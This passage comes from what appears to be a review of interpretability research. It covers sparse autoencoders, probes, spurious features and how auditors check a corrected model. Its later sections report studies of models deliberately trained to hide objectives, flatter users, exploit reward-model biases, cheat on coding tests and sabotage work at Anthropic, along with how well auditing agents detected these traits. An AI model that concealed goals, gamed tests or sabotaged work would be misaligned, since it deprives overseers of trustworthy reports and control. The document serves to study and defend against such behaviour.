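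Later work narrowed the finding. Preetum Nakkiran showed in the same year that some alterations fool a classifier without containing any useful pattern, since a new classifier trained on images altered this way learned almost nothing about ordinary images. Li, Wang and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that non-robust features were much less useful to networks that learn without labels. The original result still shows that a network can generalise from patterns people can't see. But it concerns classification, not error correction, and a repair relying on such patterns might be easy for an attacker to undo.

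Language models may have features that are hard to read for a different reason. An SAE never reproduces a model's activations exactly, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what it leaves out. They split the activation $x$ into three parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $Bx$ is the part of the error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and $\varepsilon$ is the rest of the error. About half of the error was linearly predictable, though the share varied widely between SAEs. For example, if an SAE accounts for 80% of the variation in the activations, $Bx$ might account for 10% and $\varepsilon$ for the other 10%.

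A larger dictionary might capture much of the linear part. The nonlinear part seems harder to reduce. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, its size stayed about constant as the dictionaries grew, when sparsity was held fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one trained on the nonlinear part was less accurate and its latents were less readable.

When the researchers ran the model without the parts that were missing, its predictions got worse, and each part mattered roughly in proportion to its size, so these parts aren't just noise. A developer who works only with readable latents therefore can't access some of what the model uses. But a feature that an SAE cannot isolate may still be readable by some other method.

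### Comparisons with simpler methods

If readable latents are the right units for correcting a model, they should at least do well on tasks where researchers can measure success. Smith and colleagues trained detectors to spot harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The training requests contained certain *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get round a model's safety training, and the test requests contained different ones. They hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful latents would not depend on accidental features of the training data, and so would work better on the new requests.

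The SAE probes did worse than an ordinary probe on the full activations, which was nearly perfect at detecting harmful intent, even in the new jailbreaks. A single latent wasn't enough to fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit it and also worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the SAE had probably lost information about harmful intent. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

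The researchers did find one good use for the latents, which showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They removed these differences before training any of the final detectors. This cleaning may explain part of the probe's success, though the researchers thought they could have found the problem without SAEs.

In a discussion of these results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that they provide little evidence about the value of understanding, because an algorithm had chosen the latents and nobody had used their meanings. Marks would prefer a test in which people allow or block latents according to what they represent. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the latents that people judged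 to be about gender, and did not need labelled examples that separated gender from profession.

Readable features have an advantage here, because no one can block the gender latents without knowing which ones they are. However, Marks accepts that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which makes the task less impressive as a test. Another participant doubts that developers would often be unable to create the missing labels if they put as much effort into labeling as into interpretability.

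*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind Wang and colleagues' steering score, also compares SAEs with simpler methods. It uses 500 concepts from published descriptions of Gemma latents, with examples written by a language model with and without each concept. The table gives average scores over two models for detecting these concepts and steering towards them. Detection scores are AUROC, where chance is 0.5, and the maximum steering score is 2.

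| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest that many of the descriptions were poor. When the researchers picked the latent using labelled examples instead of the descriptions, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The dictionary often had a better latent for the concept than the one whose description named it. The gap between detection and steering was larger for the probe, which was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering.

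The detection task was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, almost the same as the best SAE latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results understate how useful SAEs are because the descriptions were faulty. They replaced the descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that people had chosen for their own questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They looked for latents active in most posts with a given tag and few posts without it, discarded those that had little effect on the model's output, and kept up to 50 of the best matches.

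On several forums, latents labelled in this way steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Dropping the check on the model's output made only a modest difference, so latents that closely matched a human tag tended to steer the model well even when nobody had selected them for their effect on the output.

This is the best evidence here that readability helps with control. It is consistent with the result from Wang and colleagues, whose score was an average over latents with machine-written descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the few latents that best matched a human label. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that steering depended little on sparsity, which conflicts with the pattern in the 90-autoencoder study. Their success is limited to common topics with obvious names, such as baseball, which users already tag in their posts. No one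 has tagged the moments when a model is about to carry the wrong digit. They also describe steering as "*controlled* damage" to a model, more useful in research than in a product.

### When a plausible label is wrong

A feature's label can look convincing and still be wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that a common method would identify as representing reasoning. The method picks the latents whose activations differ most between worked solutions and ordinary text. Ma and colleagues took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

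First, they found the words that activated each latent most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. If a latent represents reasoning, these words alone shouldn't activate it much. But 45% to 90% of the latents in each combination became significantly more active. Some of these effects were small. In the combinations they report in most detail, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the latents.

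They then used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to test 248 of the latents that had passed. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what each latent detected, then tried to show that the latent didn't detect reasoning. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated the latent, and reworded real reasoning so that the latent stopped activating. It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

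Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such phrases. Suppose reasoning contributes 0.1 to the activations along each of 100 directions, while the word "wait", which often appears in reasoning, contributes 1 along a single direction. The two contributions have the same total strength, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1^2$. In their simplified model, the sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every value and sets any value smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the signal for "wait" falls to 0.8 and the signal for reasoning disappears. The SAE then has a clear latent for "wait" but none for the reasoning.

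The standard for a genuine reasoning feature was strict. A latent had to ignore wording completely, and Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Perhaps few latents of any kind would pass. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents, in which case no single one could represent it. Their results show that the usual evidence for a "reasoning" label is too weak, not that these models lack reasoning.

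Such a label could be worse for a developer than no label. A developer who penalised one of these latents to discourage faulty reasoning might only teach the model to stop writing "Let's break down". If the latent had no label, the developer would know that its meaning hadn't been established.

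## When a feature that predicts errors stands for something else

A developer who trains against a feature without interpreting it doesn't know why it accompanies the model's errors. That may not matter on the data where they found the feature. But the feature may stand for something that only happens to coincide with errors there, and that accompanies correct answers on other inputs. This is the strongest technical argument for interpretation, because someone who knew what the feature meant could predict where the correction would do harm.

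### When a correction does more good than harm

Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths problems and gets 300 wrong. A feature is active on 180 of the wrong answers and 70 of the right ones. It predicts errors well, since 72% of the answers where it is active are wrong, compared with 16% of the rest. Training against it fixes 90 of those 180 wrong answers and breaks 7 of the 70 right ones, so the model's accuracy rises from 70% to 78.3%.

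Now suppose the feature actually responds to answers that don't end with a result in a box. On the original problems, the model mostly left out the box when its reasoning went wrong and it stopped early. The next 1,000 questions come from people who never asked for a box, and many of the model's right answers don't have one. The model again gets 300 wrong, but the feature is active on only 50 of these and on 350 right answers. If the correction still fixes wrong answers and breaks right ones at the same rates, accuracy falls.

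| | Wrong answers with the feature | Right answers with the feature | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 180 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 90 | 7 | 78.3% |
| New questions | 50 of 300 | 350 of 700 | 25 | 35 | 69.0% |

In general, let $W$ and $R$ be the numbers of wrong and right answers on which the feature is active. If training fixes a share $f$ of the wrong ones and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, the number of right answers changes by $fW - bR$. The correction therefore helps when

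$$\frac{W}{R} > \frac{b}{f}$$

In the example, $b/f = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so the correction helps when the feature is active on more than one wrong answer for every five right ones. The ratio of wrong to right answers with the feature active was 2.57 on the original problems and 0.14 on the new questions.

Even a feature unrelated to errors would pass this threshold, because it would be active on three wrong answers for every seven right ones, a ratio of 0.43. The feature does harm only if it is clearly more common on right answers than on wrong ones. But if training broke answers at the same rate as it fixed them, the feature would have to be active on more wrong answers than right ones for training to help.

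The condition assumes that $f$ and $b$ stay the same on new inputs and that training doesn't affect answers where the feature is inactive, and either assumption could fail. It also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If breaking a right answer does $c$ times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, the threshold becomes $cb/f$.

Real corrections can fall on either side of the threshold. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make two language models better at spotting patients who needed urgent care. They changed activations rather than weights, but the same arithmetic applies. In one model, suppressing 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards and broke 25 of 47 correct detections, for a net loss of 8. Suppressing random concepts gave similar results. In the other model, adding a direction that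 distinguished detected hazards from missed ones fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and broke 4 of 65 correct detections, for a net gain of 15.

These counts cover only the hazards, so they leave out any new false alarms about patients who were fine. False alarms could matter a great deal in use, because hazards made up only 12 of the 200 real patient messages, compared with 132 of the 200 cases that a physician wrote for the study.

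A developer can make a correction more likely to work by intervening less often. The method in *Legible Failures* (2026) changes a model's activations only when a probe disagrees with the model's output, and it raised accuracy on all eight models tested. In another test, on six models, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material.

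Other probes have done less well on new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes could do well when researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of data, but that the relationship between activations and correctness seemed to change from one kind to another. When that relationship changes, the activations still contain information about errors, but the direction learned from the original data no longer detects it.

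### Good reasoning or finished answers

The missing box in the example comes from *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, in which Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning. They collected 2,000 solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning, half with high rewards and half with low ones, and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions.

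As a whole, the latents barely separated good solutions from bad. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.005. When they kept only the latents that individually distinguished the groups and compressed these into a simpler map, it rose to 0.79. Some of that rise was inevitable, because they had chosen the latents for separating the groups and then measured how well the groups separated. To find out what the latents were picking up, they ran four controls:

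- *Text alone.* A classifier that saw only the words and short phrases in each solution reached an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.75 on solutions kept out of its training. Nobody needed the model's activations to tell the groups apart.
- *Text without the obvious cues.* After the researchers deleted digits and answer formatting, the classifier still scored between 0.83 and 0.85, so it didn't depend on these.
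- *Structure alone.* A classifier with only three facts about each solution reached 0.70. These were its length, whether the model had closed its reasoning section, and whether it had put an answer in a box. Boxes appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones.
- *A different SAE.* An existing SAE for the same model, trained on ordinary text, had a silhouette score of 0.012. Picking out its 50 most useful latents raised this only to 0.02. The score of 0.79 therefore depended on an SAE fitted to these particular solutions.

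Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflected whether the solution was complete. That is plausible, but their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence against "good reasoning" as the explanation. The structural score was 0.70, plus or minus 0.20. The text classifier also did just as well without the answer cues, so the two groups must have differed in other wording too.

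For this analysis, the study reports only single runs on one model, so it doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. It also lacks a comparison SAE trained on similar solutions that weren't sorted by reward, which would have shown whether the sorting mattered.

Completeness can be a useful cue, since an unfinished solution deserves a low reward and teaching a model to finish would correct some real errors. But relying on it can cause problems if the developer believes that the model now reasons better, or uses the model where a solution's form doesn't reliably show whether it is correct, as happened with the Countdown probe that came to reward orderly prose.

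Interpreting the features might not have exposed the confound. Nagilla and colleagues interpreted two of the features that best separated the groups. One responded to mathematical symbols and the other to procedural words such as "formula" and "remember". Neither description mentions finishing an answer. The researchers found the confound by counting words and checking the format.

### An error the labels cannot show

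Nagilla and colleagues could rely on the reward to mark most bad solutions as bad, but in the best-known argument for readable models, the labels themselves were the problem.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

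Another system in the project was less accurate but expressed what it learned as rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A model that used the rule to send them home would have deprived them of the treatment that lowered their risk.

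The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma field from the data. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks might have learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

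Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and trained a more accurate model that people could still read:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ records whether the patient died, and $g$ converts a probability into log odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the predicted risk. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of facts. An average patient has a total score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If asthma contributed −0.5, the total would be −2.7 and the predicted risk about 6%.

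A doctor looking at the asthma graph could see that the model wrongly lowered the risk for patients with asthma, then set the graph to zero or redraw it. The model's AUROC was 0.857, versus 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care too. No one on the original project had noticed either pattern.

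An error penalty computed from the same labels would not have exposed any of this. Suppose 5 of 100 asthma patients die after intensive care, but 20 would have died at home. Judged by the labels, a model that predicts a 5% risk has no error for a feature to predict, while one that predicts 20% looks wrong. Training against the feature behind the 20% estimate would push the model towards the dangerous estimate of 5%.

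More test data from the same hospitals wouldn't help, because those patients received the same care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) notes that a model is "rewarded with high accuracy on test set" for learning such patterns. He adds that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer may only need to know what happens to patients under the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

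The case is strong evidence for readable models, but weaker evidence for reading the internal features of a neural network. Each of the 46 inputs already had a name, and the 2015 model combined them in a way that people could follow. The project team could also have tested the neural network without reading its internal features, by switching each patient's asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and comparing the predictions. They could have checked all 46 inputs this way, but a photograph or a page of text has no such list of named inputs to check.

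Someone also had to recognise that the asthma pattern was dangerous. A reader who knew nothing about how hospitals treat asthma might have taken the graph for a medical discovery. Caruana and colleagues stress that their graphs show correlations, not causes. For example, the predicted risk jumps at about age 67, and they can't say whether this reflects retirement, a change in health insurance or an accident of the data.

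### Whether tests can replace reading

A developer could argue that careful testing will show whether a feature is safe to use, even if nobody interprets it. They can compare the feature with simpler predictors, test it on held-out groups of data, or change it and observe how the model behaves. Each test can rule out some confounds.

Comparing a feature with simpler predictors can show that it adds little to what is already obvious, but only if those predictors are strong. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts when misleading shortcuts will affect a language model's answers about physics. The probe beat a classifier based on word counts by 0.11 in AUROC, but it beat a predictor based on the model's own uncertainty by only 0.033, which could easily be chance. A developer who had made only the first comparison would have thought the probe much more informative than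 it was.

Held-out groups help when the suspected confound and the error don't always occur together in the new data. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, predicted whether programs written by two language models were correct. Their predictors often still worked on a different set of programming problems, but largely because they detected problems that the model tended to fail. They were much worse at picking the correct program from several attempts at the same problem. In the example of the 1,000 answers, a feature that only marked hard problems could also be active on 180 wrong answers and 70 right ones. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would reveal this.

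A feature can predict errors on new data without representing what its labels suggest. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four language models answer questions about maths and films, then asked each model whether its answers were correct. A model's judgement usually matches the truth, so a probe trained to detect right answers might instead detect answers the model approves of. Lu therefore looked at cases where the model misjudged its answer. A probe for correctness should score right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed.

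Lu derived directions from right and wrong answers in one subject, without using the models' judgements, and tested them on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the directions tended to score wrong answers the model had endorsed higher than right ones (AUROC 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed order). The model's own judgement was the part of the signal that carried over best between subjects. A correction based on such a signal might miss the mistakes a model is most confident about. Lu deliberately selected cases where the model's judgement conflicted with the right answer, so the results don't show how common such cases are in ordinary use.

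Causal experiments can reveal features that accompany a behaviour without affecting it. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes pushing a model's activations along a direction that a probe used to estimate a problem's difficulty. The probe's readings changed, but the model reasoned for just as long. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 latents associated with medical hazards, and changing the top 20 altered none of the model's answers about hazards. Such experiments can also give a developer reason to doubt a plausible label. In a small test, Ma and colleagues amplified three latents that a standard method had identified as "reasoning" features, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%.

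Campos and colleagues used a causal experiment to choose what their probe would read. They copied parts of a model's activations from one program to another to find the part that transferred the model's verdict ("correct" or "incorrect"). For one model, a probe that read only this part was the best at predicting when the verdict was reliable after a change of programming language, beating the best non-causal method by an average of 0.04 in AUROC. The advantage was not consistent for the other model or for a change of problem set.

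A causal experiment can also make a feature look sound when it isn't. If the pneumonia networks had learned the asthma pattern, changing the asthma entry would have changed their predictions, as expected of a feature that matters. The experiment would have shown that the networks used asthma, but not that using it was dangerous.

Another weakness of most of these tests is that someone has to think of the confound first. Nagilla and colleagues thought to count boxes, and Lu thought to ask the models for their own opinions, but some shortcuts are much harder to guess. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes training data in which researchers planted cues that agreed with the right answer. One cue was whether the final answer appeared at an even or odd position in the model's written working. When the researchers broke the link between the cue and the right answer,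 models that reasoned in the usual step-by-step way generally followed the cue instead of working out the answer.

### Automating the suspicion

The best reply to this objection is to have a program generate the suspicions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do this for text classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each one as a short piece of code that can check any text for the pattern.
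2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, provided the association also holds in a separate part of the data.
3. A language model edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and a different one checks the edits. If the classifier's prediction shifts, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
4. The code for each confirmed pattern sorts the training data into groups, which the researchers use to retrain the classifier or adjust its training.

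They tested the method on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search found shortcuts that were already known, such as treating words like "never" as a sign of contradiction. Of the ten patterns the search kept, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was very strongly associated with contradictions in the data, but neither model used it, so a developer who looked only at the data would have tried to correct a fault that didn't exist.

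In a second task, detecting toxic comments, BERT's lowest accuracy on any group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% using groups that people labelled by hand. Without being given any groups to look for, the search found patterns for six of the benchmark's eight identity groups, all except "male" and "female".

This weakens the case for reading a network's internals, because the method found several shortcuts without interpreting any internal features. It produced a readable account of them in terms of the text rather than the activations. However, it can find only patterns that someone can write as a rule about the input. Ravuru and Srivastava say it can't detect shortcuts based on topic, style or deeper meaning. It also can't always isolate a pattern, because an edit that removes one may change other things about the text.

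A search of this kind also can't show whether a pattern is legitimate. If someone had run one on the pneumonia records, it might have found that a network associated asthma with survival, but a doctor would still have had to explain why the network shouldn't use that association.

### Whether explanations reveal what nobody suspects

If interpretation has a special role here, it should be to reveal confounds that nobody thought to test for. Early evidence on this was discouraging. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images, so that the model would learn to rely on this misleading signal.

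They then tried three kinds of explanation. Heat maps showed which parts of an image influenced the prediction, concept scores measured the influence of a concept that the user had named, and rankings listed the training images that most affected the prediction. When the researchers knew to look for the tag, heat maps and concept scores could confirm that the model relied on it, but neither worked well for the blur. When the researchers looked only at explanations for ordinary images, as someone unaware of the signal would have to, none of the methods conclusively revealed the fault. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it.

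Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Among people who didn't know about the misleading signal, the faulty model's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, which was not low enough to count as rejecting it. Among those who had been warned, only people using concept scores rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. Someone has to name the concept before it can be scored, so concept scores can help confirm a suspected problem but can't easily reveal one that nobody suspects.

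Not everyone reached that conclusion, even then. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to measure how well explanations detect unknown signals, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". Both papers predate the use of SAEs on large language models, so their results can't show how well current methods work.

More recent work provides some support for interpreting a model's internals. SAE latents revealed formatting differences in Smith and colleagues' jailbreak data, which is close to what advocates of interpretation hope to find, although an SAE probably wasn't essential for finding them.

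*NeuroFaith* (2025) gives another example, from questions that require an intermediate fact. A language model correctly answered "France" but wrongly gave Alain Resnais as the intermediate fact. Resnais did not appear in the researchers' interpretations of the model's activations either, and they classified the case as a shortcut. It would not have received an error label, because the final answer was right. But the researchers knew which intermediate fact to expect, and the wrong one in the model's written explanation already suggested a problem. They might also have missed a step that was there, because of their method for reading the activations.

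There is still little evidence that current methods can find shortcuts nobody expects. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which argues for using interpretation to predict how models behave, calls detecting spurious correlations "a significant challenge" for these methods. It reports that SAEs have shown promise when the misleading feature is simple, but often fail on data unlike the data used to build them. The developer of the 1,000-answer model would most need to know what the feature meant when the model was given such unfamiliar data.

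## What an auditor can check after a correction

The developer who corrects a model usually also chooses the tests that show the correction worked. An *audit* is an examination by someone who did not make the correction and who may think of different tests. The auditor has to establish that the fault is gone and hasn't moved elsewhere, that nothing else broke, and that the developer can revise the correction if it was wrong. The auditor can test the model's behaviour, train new probes on its activations, or try to interpret its features.

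Behavioural tests are the most direct way to check that the fault has gone, but passing them only limits how often it could still occur. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So 300 clean answers are good evidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time on inputs of that kind. With 29 clean answers, one for each test prompt in the BLOCK-EM study, the limit would be about 10%. A new probe can show whether the activations still contain information about the fault, as they did after Wehner and Fritz penalised toxicity. But a model may need that information to avoid the fault. Reading the features could suggest how the model uses the information, and steering could test whether that explanation is right.

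An auditor will find it harder to check that the fault hasn't moved. In the BLOCK-EM experiment, misalignment returned under long training, and ordinary test prompts exposed it. But if a fault moves to inputs that nobody tests, a new probe will probably miss it too, because probes learn from labeled examples and nobody is likely to have labeled those inputs. Reading features doesn't require labels for a particular fault, so in principle it has the best chance of finding one in an unexpected place.

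Standard benchmarks can show whether the correction broke something else, and a feature's meaning can suggest which other skills to test. Probes help only if the auditor already suspects a particular loss.

To revise the correction, the developer mostly needs good records. They can switch off a steering vector immediately, but they need the earlier weights to undo retraining. If they want to keep part of the correction, knowing what each penalised feature does would help them decide which ones to stop penalising. They could also stop penalising the features one at a time and repeat the tests after each change.

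### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find out what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was trained on data that included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes and advice that doesn't send people to a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor has to go beyond noticing individual preferences,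 such as the chocolate, and discover that the model is knowingly exploiting errors in reward models.

People can attempt this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the task to AI agents that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to success. The researchers had used this task to develop the agents, so the success rates may be lower on a new model.

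The interpretability tool in those runs may have been useful mainly as another way to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without them.

Their own tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, uses two copies of the audited model. One copy turns an activation $h$ into a short description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

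$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text.

With this tool, agents could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and found that the descriptions of the model's activations contained the phrase "known reward model biases". An SAE trained on similar general text did not help. When the agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the search worked well by itself and the tool added nothing. The tool mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

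Access to the internals can therefore make up for missing training data, at least in this case. The evidence is a little weaker because both copies started with the audited model's weights, which had already been trained on the invented documents. Some of the descriptions may have come from that training rather than from the activation. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

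### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a much larger set of models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, for a total of 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

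The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with chat alone and with some of the additional tools.

| Additional tool | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Records of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| A helper model writes the opening words of many answers | No | 51.6% |
| A helper model gets the audited model to write users' messages | No | 53.2% |
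| A helper model gets the audited model to continue many pieces of plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The five tools that used activations helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%, but the best tool that didn't use activations reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools that used activations lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points. For the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

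Internal features did make a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active latents pointed to regulation and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with two of the tools that didn't use activations. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the tools that used activations helped, but the agent almost always found the behaviour once it could make the model write users' messages, because the imaginary users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

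Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools gave it false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

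These results are a reason not to assume that access to internals makes an audit better. But they may depend as much on the agent as on the tools, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model and much stronger ones are now available. The behaviours came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find than faults that develop in ordinary training. The tools that didn't use activations still required more access than a public chat window provides, because the auditor had to write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format.

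The more serious gap for an auditor checking a correction is that every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that had none. This matters because a successfully corrected model should no longer have the fault.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, two harmless and three that they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. They used an automated agent that examined only the models' behaviour. A human auditor then read the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost among thousands of conversations.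 The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the experiment shows only that behavioural tests and a careful reader can catch overt faults.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

An auditor who is checking a correction may have the model from before the correction as well as the one from after it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows how much this comparison can reveal. The researchers ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

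$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\big)$$

Here $j$ is the position of the token and $N$ is the number of texts. The researchers then looked for words that matched this difference and used the difference to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes, and its matching words included "Culinary". When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about cake baking.

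They gave these clues to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models after asking each at most five questions. The best agent without the clues identified it for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. Finer details were harder to identify. The agent with the clues scored at least 4 out of 5 on these for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

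This is the strongest result here in favour of looking inside a model, but it depends on the training being narrow. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left few traces or none, and adding unrelated text to the narrow training data removed most of the traces. An auditor can use the traces to tell what the training was about, but not whether it worked. That could help them check a developer's account of a correction. If the developer said they had trained only on sums and the traces were about medicine, the auditor would have a good reason to ask for the training data.

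An AI agent did the reading in this experiment, so the result may not support human interpretability. But the agent's conclusion that a model had learned about cakes is readable in the sense used so far, because anyone can check it by asking the model about cakes. If the agent had reported only that the model passed, people would have to trust the agent much as they had to trust the model.

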